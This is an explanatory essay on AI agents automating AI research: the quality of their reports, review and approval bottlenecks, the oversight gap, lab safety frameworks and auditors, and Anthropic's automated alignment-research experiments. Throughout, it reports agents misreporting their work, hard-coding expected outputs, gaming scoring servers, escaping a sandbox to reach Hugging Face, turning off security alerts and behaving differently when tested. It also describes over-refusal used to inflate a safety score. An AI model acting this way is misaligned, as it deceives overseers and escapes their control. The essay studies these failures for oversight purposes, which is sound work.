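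The write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to take advantage of random variation, a small-scale version of the thousand-candidate problem. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports explained their methods at length, although the methods did little and drew on existing work that the agents barely acknowledged. An ablation would have shown how little the methods did, and a literature search would have found the earlier work, but someone had to suspect these problems before they would run either check.

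The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

This was a single task, and the comparison was demanding because Owen and Bye measured the agents against SDPO, a human project that had worked. Many human projects with the same budget would have failed. The findings about the write-ups don't depend on that comparison.

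A wider test supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set the problems. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check. Most often, the papers described work the system had not done. Others gave figures that did not match the system's own logs, and in 21 cases the system narrowed the problem without saying so.

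GPT-6 Astra produced 11 violation-free papers out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol produced six and Claude Opus 5.5 produced four. The other six systems produced none. Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Even so, a company using one of the weaker systems would have been wrong to trust any report without checking it.

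Agents can also be selective about criticism. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to several automatic review tools. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One human reviewer thought the results came from choices the agent made after seeing the data.

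Agents do better with more routine interpretation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives an estimated success rate of 58% for analysis at OpenAI between August and October 2026, but warns that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. OpenAI puts the rate at 79% for the narrower job of monitoring training runs.

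Outsiders also hear about a skewed selection of AI research, because reports of AI contributions are biased towards successes (METR, 2026). *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers removed the main method from five award-level papers and gave an agent running on GPT-5 three attempts per paper to beat the remaining baselines. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the human researchers' own method. Someone who heard only about that run would conclude that the agent could outdo leading researchers, when it usually failed to beat even the baselines. GPT-5 is now an old model, but reporting every run is still the way to correct this bias.

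### What a reviewer's acceptance is worth

Several teams have offered acceptance by peer review as evidence that AI systems can do research. In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, which generated ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote the papers and reviewed them with a language model. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by its successor, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance.

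That was a milestone because it showed that a system could get from an idea to a paper that informed readers would take seriously. It was much weaker evidence that the paper's findings were correct, because reviewers judge mostly from the text and seldom rerun the experiments. The faults that the Carnegie Mellon team found, such as invented work and figures that contradict the logs, are easy to miss in a well-written paper.

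Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues chose shadow evaluations partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched and too dependent on chance. If reviewers accepted weak papers 30% of the time, a team that submitted three would have a 66% chance of getting at least one accepted ($1 - 0.7^3$), so the number of attempts matters as much as the acceptance.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported all four of their attempts to produce a machine learning paper using six language-model agents, each responsible for part of the research process. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth passed human and AI review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The recurring faults they list include favoring whatever was common in the training data and drifting from the planned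 method when the experiments became difficult.

Replication is a better test of whether a finding is true, and machines can do some of it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they hid one figure of results and gave an agent an hour to reproduce the experiment behind it, at a smaller scale if necessary. An AI judge could inspect the agent's code and log, and rerun the code. To check the judge, they collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers who had a doctorate or were working towards one.

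Faraday, a fairly small model trained on these tasks, directed GPT-5.5 as its programmer and did better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It was also more likely to build the mechanism a paper described, while other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code. The contract company could use an agent like this to repeat a winning experiment from its description alone. If the agent got a different result, a person would know where to look first. A matching result would be weaker evidence if both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots.

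### Whether a result that works needs an explanation

Some engineers would call this interpretation optional. If a training method does better on fresh data, with several seeds, on larger models and on other tasks, a company can use it without knowing why it works. People already use large neural networks every day, although nobody can fully explain them. Insisting on an explanation would have ruled out DiscoRL, which beat rules that people understood. It could also favour weaker results that come with an appealing explanation.

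This argument is strong when the tests cover the conditions in which the company will use the result, and when failures do little harm and are easy to see. For example, a new way to divide matrices into blocks needs to be correct and fast on the chips that run it. Engineers can measure both, so they don't need a theory of why those particular blocks work best.

The argument weakens as the conditions of use become less like those of the tests. Falck and colleagues write that the innovations agents find by raising a benchmark score tend not to generalise, and companies can least afford to try every candidate on the most expensive models. An explanation then helps people decide what to try. Lion's developers understood its uniform steps, so they knew to lower the learning rate. A company that replaced AdamW with Lion without changing the settings might well have concluded that Lion didn't work.

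Explaining a result can also improve the search, as it did when the FunSearch team noticed a symmetry in its winning program. Several teams also discovered, by reading the programs, that their best candidates were cheating.

Interpreting what the search found also matters in the longer term. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers expect automated AI research to impair people's ability to understand and control AI. A single opaque optimizer would hardly matter, but if each generation of models is trained with rules that nobody can explain and then designs the next rules, people will have less and less basis for predicting how new models will behave.

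Agents can also write explanations, but given the poor record of their reports, a fluent one deserves little trust by itself. Falck and colleagues borrow a standard from the physicist David Deutsch that a good explanation is hard to vary, so a small adjustment can't make it fit contrary evidence. If an agent says the contract model improved because it handles long documents better, the improvement should nearly disappear on one-page contracts. Someone at the company can ask the agent for that prediction before the test and compare it with the result, even if they can't follow the code.

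## Reviewing the work and approving its use

Suppose the new contract model has passed its tests on fresh data, and the research agent has delivered the code that trains and runs it. Before anyone relies on the model, an engineer has to check that the code does what it should and breaks nothing else. Then someone with the authority has to approve the model's use. Even if the company finds nothing wrong with the model, it might still require a lawyer to read each answer before a client sees it. Better AI systems can take over more of the checking, but the company remains answerable for the approval.

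### Anthropic's review problem

Figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 show how quickly code that needs checking can accumulate. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

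Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity more than quality, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, which the company suspects is still somewhat high. This doesn't reduce reviewers' work much, because someone still has to read the lines that add little.

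Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If checking the fixes took a tenth as long as a person would need to write them, one reviewer would need almost five months to check them all.

Anthropic has also automated some of the checking. A Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool helps, but it would still have missed most of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, which also take up people's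 time. When Claude writes the code as well as reviewing it, the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots.

### What happens when reading falls behind

Imagine a company whose reviewers can read 40,000 lines a day with proper care, while its engineers and agents produce 10,000. Output then doubles three times, to 80,000. For the first two doublings the reviewers keep up, so the company may not notice a problem coming. After the third, the backlog grows by 40,000 lines a day:

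$$B(t) = (80{,}000 - 40{,}000)\,t$$

After 20 working days, 800,000 lines are waiting, and a change that joins the queue waits another 20 days for review. By then, the agents will have built further changes on top of it.

Few companies would accept that delay. They are more likely to let reviewers skim, or to merge some code unread. Suppose there is one serious error in every 1,000 lines, and a careful reader finds 60% of the errors in the code that he or she reads. If the reviewers keep reading carefully but cover only what they have time for, the daily figures are:

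| Lines produced | Lines read | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 80 | 24 | 56 |

Output has risen eightfold, while missed errors have risen fourteenfold, from four a day to 56. Getting back to four a day without more reviewing would require code with a fourteenth as many errors per line. An automated reviewer that caught a third of the 56 would still leave about 37.

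The company can do better by choosing which code people read. Suppose 4,000 of the 80,000 lines affect the evaluator, the agents' permissions or clients' data. Reviewers could spend three times as long as usual on those lines, which would take as much time as reading 12,000 lines at their normal pace. In the rest of the day, they could read a random 37% of the other code. Using a fixed rule to decide which files are sensitive is safer than asking the agent that wrote the change.

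### The oversight gap

A backlog of code is one example of what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing output for errors. A company can have the capacity for oversight, with enough reviewers and good tools, and still skip the review to save money or through negligence.

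Automation can increase the need for oversight by producing more experiments, code and decisions per day. The need also grows if AI systems make more errors than people do, whether from lack of ability, poisoned training data or reward hacking. Faster progress also makes oversight more important, because a decision to train the next model could lead to a larger jump in capability than it would today.

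At the same time, people may become less able to check the work. Results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics, and the company may employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from working on the code themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Chan and colleagues also worry that a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few others able to object.

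Other effects make review easier. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it, unless their employer gives them other work. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better models may also make fewer mistakes. But the logs may become less useful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The newest models can manipulate that reasoning, and can complete some complex tasks without writing any.

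Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to show which way the balance is moving. Six of them bear most directly on the part that people play:

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its checks catch an AI system told to sabotage the research | The AI might never do this unprompted, and the test may be unrealistic |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions on training runs, computing budgets and releases, and who oversaw it | Staff may understate AI's role |
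| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output, compared with other work | Hours don't show how closely people looked |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-made work, by type of review and time of discovery | Companies may define defects differently, and some defects stay hidden |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Hiring also changes for other reasons |
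| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without a person's approval | Practice may differ from the written rule |

The metrics are more useful in combination. If AI contributes to more of the important decisions while defects in its work also become more common, the company has reason to worry. If review hours stay level while output grows eightfold, each piece of work gets, on average, an eighth of the review time it did before. Most of these metrics measure what has already happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act late.

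### How well people catch the errors

The example assumed a 60% catch rate because the true figure is hard to obtain. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Their retrospectives would show how often this happens, but they rate retrospectives as the most laborious way for companies to track oversight.

Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers do better when they have an independent way to check the result or know the subject from their own work. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve caught cheating programs mainly from charts and pictures, and the researchers who found serious faults in agents' papers had studied the same questions themselves. Neither study measured what share of the problems reviewers caught.

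Human judgment can take hours even after an automated system detects a problem, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September 2026, an agent training on a search task exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or an automatic rule still has to give that order.

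A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors. If it hides 50 known faults in machine-written changes and the reviewers find 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

The true rate is then probably between 46% and 74%. With 200 planted faults, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The planted faults need to resemble the ones agents really make, or the result will make the reviewers look better than they are. The company also has to remove every planted fault before the code goes into use.

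### The laboratories' own rules

Developers wrote most of the rules about who approves their advanced AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe the thresholds that three leading laboratories have set for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a gain over 2024 equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

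OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked risks, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the next threshold, "Critical", also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

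Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leaders, whose company benefits from going ahead, make the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

OpenAI began to revise these rules after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Hugging Face held the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

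1. Research. OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. It relies mainly on this isolation and on monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave as intended.
2. Internal deployment. Employees use the model for real work. It can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its computing infrastructure.
3. External deployment. People and organisations outside the company get access.

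Before using a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave. OpenAI also tests how easily monitors can spot misconduct. 日本時事新聞 reports that before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks, publishes the results, and looks again at the alerts from internal use. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Monitoring continues throughout because agents in training take far too many actions for people to look at each one.

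When AI designs AI, the decision to allow internal use may be the most important of these. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that internal models already help to shape and monitor their successors. A capable model could sabotage researchers' experimental code or hide unwelcome results long before the public hears of it. An outsider who hijacked such a model could do the same. For this reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares research agents to insiders with access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models.

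The evidence for deciding whether to approve a model is imperfect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores are useful for comparing models but do not reliably predict how often a given model will misbehave.

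OpenAI also wants an approval point inside the research stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge in ways that are hard to predict.

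### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company has committed to technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

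Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The accord also sets no common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves."

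OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and test whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and talk to the staff responsible.

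The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the deal falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These terms give outsiders a better chance of finding out whether OpenAI's approvals were justified, though OpenAI still makes the decision to approve.

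### What the law reaches

Few laws apply to AI that a laboratory uses only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers can comply without asking the state's permission to use a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the requirements of both the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It provides for risk assessments during development as well as after release.

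Courts can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, ITPro reports, and the state's attorney general called the breach at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Several proposals would go further. Pachocki wants the laboratories' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers continue to thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and made safe, even as machines take over the process. It also recommends that developers detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.

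Sarma and colleagues at RAND worry more about how little people outside the laboratories know. No AI system that a developer has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But the companies don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. RAND therefore designed its policy options to work across a range of possible speeds of progress. The think tank IFP concentrates on the government's ability to respond. It wants Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and the centre to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Reporting and expertise would help a government judge whether it needs to require approval, but the question of who should give that approval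 would remain open.

### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person will make a real decision. Chan and colleagues warn that approval could be perfunctory, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The approver may be reading an agent's summary of tests that agents ran on code nobody has read in full. Refusing approval immediately delays the work and costs money, while the harm from a bad approval may never come. If nothing goes wrong for months, people will check less carefully.

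Too many requests can also make it impossible for a person to consider each one properly. If agents ask for permission 400 times a day and each request needs a minute's thought, one person would spend almost seven hours a day answering them. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on a tool that screens the agent's actions and refers the risky ones back to them. This leaves employees with fewer requests to review, but they then depend on the tool to recognise which actions are risky.

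It is hard to tell from the outside whether approval is working, because a careful approver and a careless one can have similar approval rates. Suppose a company receives 200 proposals a year and four of them are dangerous. A careful approver who stops three of the four, and wrongly refuses two good ones, approves 195, or 97.5%. Someone who signs everything approves 100%, including all four dangerous proposals.

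People have refused to let work go ahead, even when refusing delayed major projects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model in August until it could meet stricter security controls, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after an agent had reached an outside chatbot. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Because some of these pauses followed an incident, they are better evidence that people can stop a project than that planned reviews find problems first. The August pause is stronger evidence for planned reviews, since the company's own evaluations had suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

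Requiring approval can also improve the earlier work. A team that has to present a safety case will collect evidence during training, when it can still change course, and a named person who is accountable for the result has a reason to ask awkward questions. These benefits disappear if everyone expects approval to be granted.

So a company should ask people for fewer approvals and give them more time for each. For the contract model, they should approve or refuse each new version before clients can use it, and any change to what the agents may do. The approver should write down beforehand what would lead to a refusal, get some of the evidence from people who didn't build the model, and be free to keep the old version in place until any open questions are answered. The company can occasionally submit a proposal with a known serious flaw, much as it plants errors for its code reviewers, to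 see whether anyone refuses it.

The person giving approval also has to state what it covers. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned the alerts off, though nobody had approved the loss of monitoring.

People disagree about whether a company's approval is enough for the largest decisions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September that whether and how to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" and on preserving human control. Neither California's act nor the White House accord gives voters or their representatives a way to make that choice.

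## One project followed from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers built a test and left almost everything else to AI agents. For five days, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 invented training methods, tested them and shared their findings. Their best method scored more than four times as high as the researchers' own. Wen and colleagues describe the project in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in enough detail to follow each stage.

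### A weak teacher and a strong student

The experiment belongs to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. One open problem in the field is how people could train a system that is better at a task than they are. That is hard to study directly, so researchers use a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model takes the place of the people and labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. If the larger model simply copies the labels, it copies the mistakes too. But it may already have learned enough about the task that training on poor labels can still make it perform better than the small model.

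They measure success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the accuracy of the larger model (the student) when it trains on correct labels, and "result" is the student's accuracy when it trains only on the teacher's labels. With a teacher that gets 60% of the test examples right, a ceiling of 80% and a result of 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative score.

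Both the ceiling and the test require correct labels. If a system understood a task better than anyone, people might not have those labels. The stand-in has a clear score because people chose tasks whose answers they already knew.

### What people supplied

Before the agents started, Wen and colleagues had prepared six things:

1. The problem and the score, which they took from a 2023 paper.
2. Two open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. These were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours.
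3. Three labelled datasets. In one, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. In the others, it had to judge whether solutions to mathematics or programming problems were correct. The researchers tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away, for example by making right and wrong programs equally common at every level of difficulty.
4. A scoring server that held the correct labels. An agent sent in its predictions and received a PGR, as often as it liked.
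5. Working code for earlier methods, with tools for training and running models.
6. A vague starting direction for each agent. One was to use tools that examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example received.

Two of the authors also set the human baseline by tuning four earlier methods for seven days. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chatbot replies.

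### What the agents did

The agents chose their own ideas, wrote the code, decided which experiments to run and analysed the results. They posted findings to a shared forum and could build on one another's code. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in model use and computing, their best method reached 0.97. In the example above, that would be a rise in accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the human baselines to start from. The agents could also check their scores without limit, which in effect made the test set part of the search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, since it was the best of many attempts. The result is good evidence that a large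 automated search can improve on a week of manual tuning when the metric is fixed. It doesn't show how an agent would compare with a researcher who had the same time and freedom.

One of the simple methods trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It scored 0.68.

Another method, which scored 0.78, corrected the teacher's labels before training on them. It estimated how reliable the teacher was on each kind of example and combined this with the student's own first impression. Suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The chance that A is better is then

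$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

so the corrected label favours A. The method trained the student on these labels, used the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeated the process.

People still had to check whether the methods were sound. Wen and colleagues write that checking took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, though they expect later agents to produce ideas that are harder to check.

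### How much guidance the agents needed

The starting directions seem to have mattered a lot. When Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without them, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions, and progressed more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human baseline, so the directions account for only part of the agents' lead over that baseline.

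The agents did worse with more detailed instructions. During development, the researchers tried a fixed sequence in which an agent proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a quick test and then trained in full. Agents without a prescribed workflow did better, because they could first check whether an idea's main assumption held by running an experiment that took little compute. Agents also did much worse with a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, than with the vague directions. Many of those ideas sounded good but didn't work, and the agents wasted compute on them.

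Wen and colleagues also argue against letting a fixed evolutionary rule choose what to try next. If a run fails because of a bad setting, such a rule may abandon the approach, whereas an agent can read the logs and fix the setting. The EvoTrias experiments supported the opposite conclusion. They are firmer evidence, because Wen and colleagues report patterns from development runs that they did not confirm at full scale.

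### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, and none of the authors had foreseen them. Some used accidental patterns in the data. On the mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was usually correct, so a student could choose it and ignore the teacher. Other agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it. Some worked out a few hidden test labels from the scores the server returned. On the programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

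Running the code is what a sensible engineer would do. It was a shortcut here only because the experiment was meant to represent tasks that nobody can check so easily, and the score didn't reflect that purpose.

The researchers patched the set-up, but the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours. Tests on less familiar examples didn't expose the patterns in the mathematics and programming data either, because those examples contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chatbot replies, which were harder to exploit, and used the other two datasets to check the results. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

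### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chatbot replies to the mathematics and programming datasets, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The best method transferred to both, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's own untrained judgment, which was much weaker for code.

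In a trial at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the researchers gained only 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a test of the best method. The full study says the trial used the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the result doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done.

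The researchers think the student model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student gave reply A only a 52% chance of being better, the combined figure would be 42%, and the teacher's label would not change. The researchers had asked the student to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. A person would still have had to notice that the method needed a stronger signal and find a way to produce one.

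### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents more practical problems. Each was a known way that models misbehave, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The researchers chose ten failures and, for each, a small open model and three to five tests. They read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from every test before accepting it.

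Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Before each half-hour training run, an agent described its method in writing, and another copy of Claude checked the code and could refuse permission. People wrote the rules for this approval but no longer approved individual experiments themselves.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. To combine the tests, Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores

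$$\sqrt[3]{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.4$$

while an ordinary average would give 0.57. A method that fails to improve even one of the tests scores zero.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

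For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures proposed 30 methods, with up to eight hours for each. Their methods covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the researchers' methods on all seven, overtaking the best of them after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model use, not counting the chips they used for training. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

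However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run. The six human ideas averaged 20%, but the best closed 68%, or 51% counting only ideas that passed a check on the model's general abilities. The best human idea and the agents' winner both built on training the model on its own honest answers so that pressure wouldn't change them. They differed mainly in their refinements, which only the agents had been able to test.

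Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Thirty searches that began with one did about as well as 30 that didn't, although all the agents could read the published research. On one failure, Chen and colleagues also gave five agents five different human ideas. The search was more varied at first, but the agents converged within about 20 methods and did no better. This casts some doubt on April's finding about starting directions, which came from one team per condition, compared with seven in August. But both results could be right, because the April directions were vague hints and the August ones were complete proposals.

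In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Anthropic reports that this closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. This is more encouraging than April's result on a commercial model. But the agent had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

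### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. On this view, people should spend their time finding measures that agents can optimise without exploiting their flaws.

The best support comes from the August study, where changing the test changed what the agents produced. In one search, agents optimised their method for a single test of whether a model obeys hidden instructions. The method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second test of the same failure, and on a third test it did 12% worse than no training. It also closed 69% of the gap on the test the researchers had held out, so it would have passed if that had been the only check.

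In another search, which lasted a week, the highest-scoring method reached 48 out of 100. The evaluator rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests, and the best acceptable method scored 22. Chen and colleagues had added a check for this because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much higher score.

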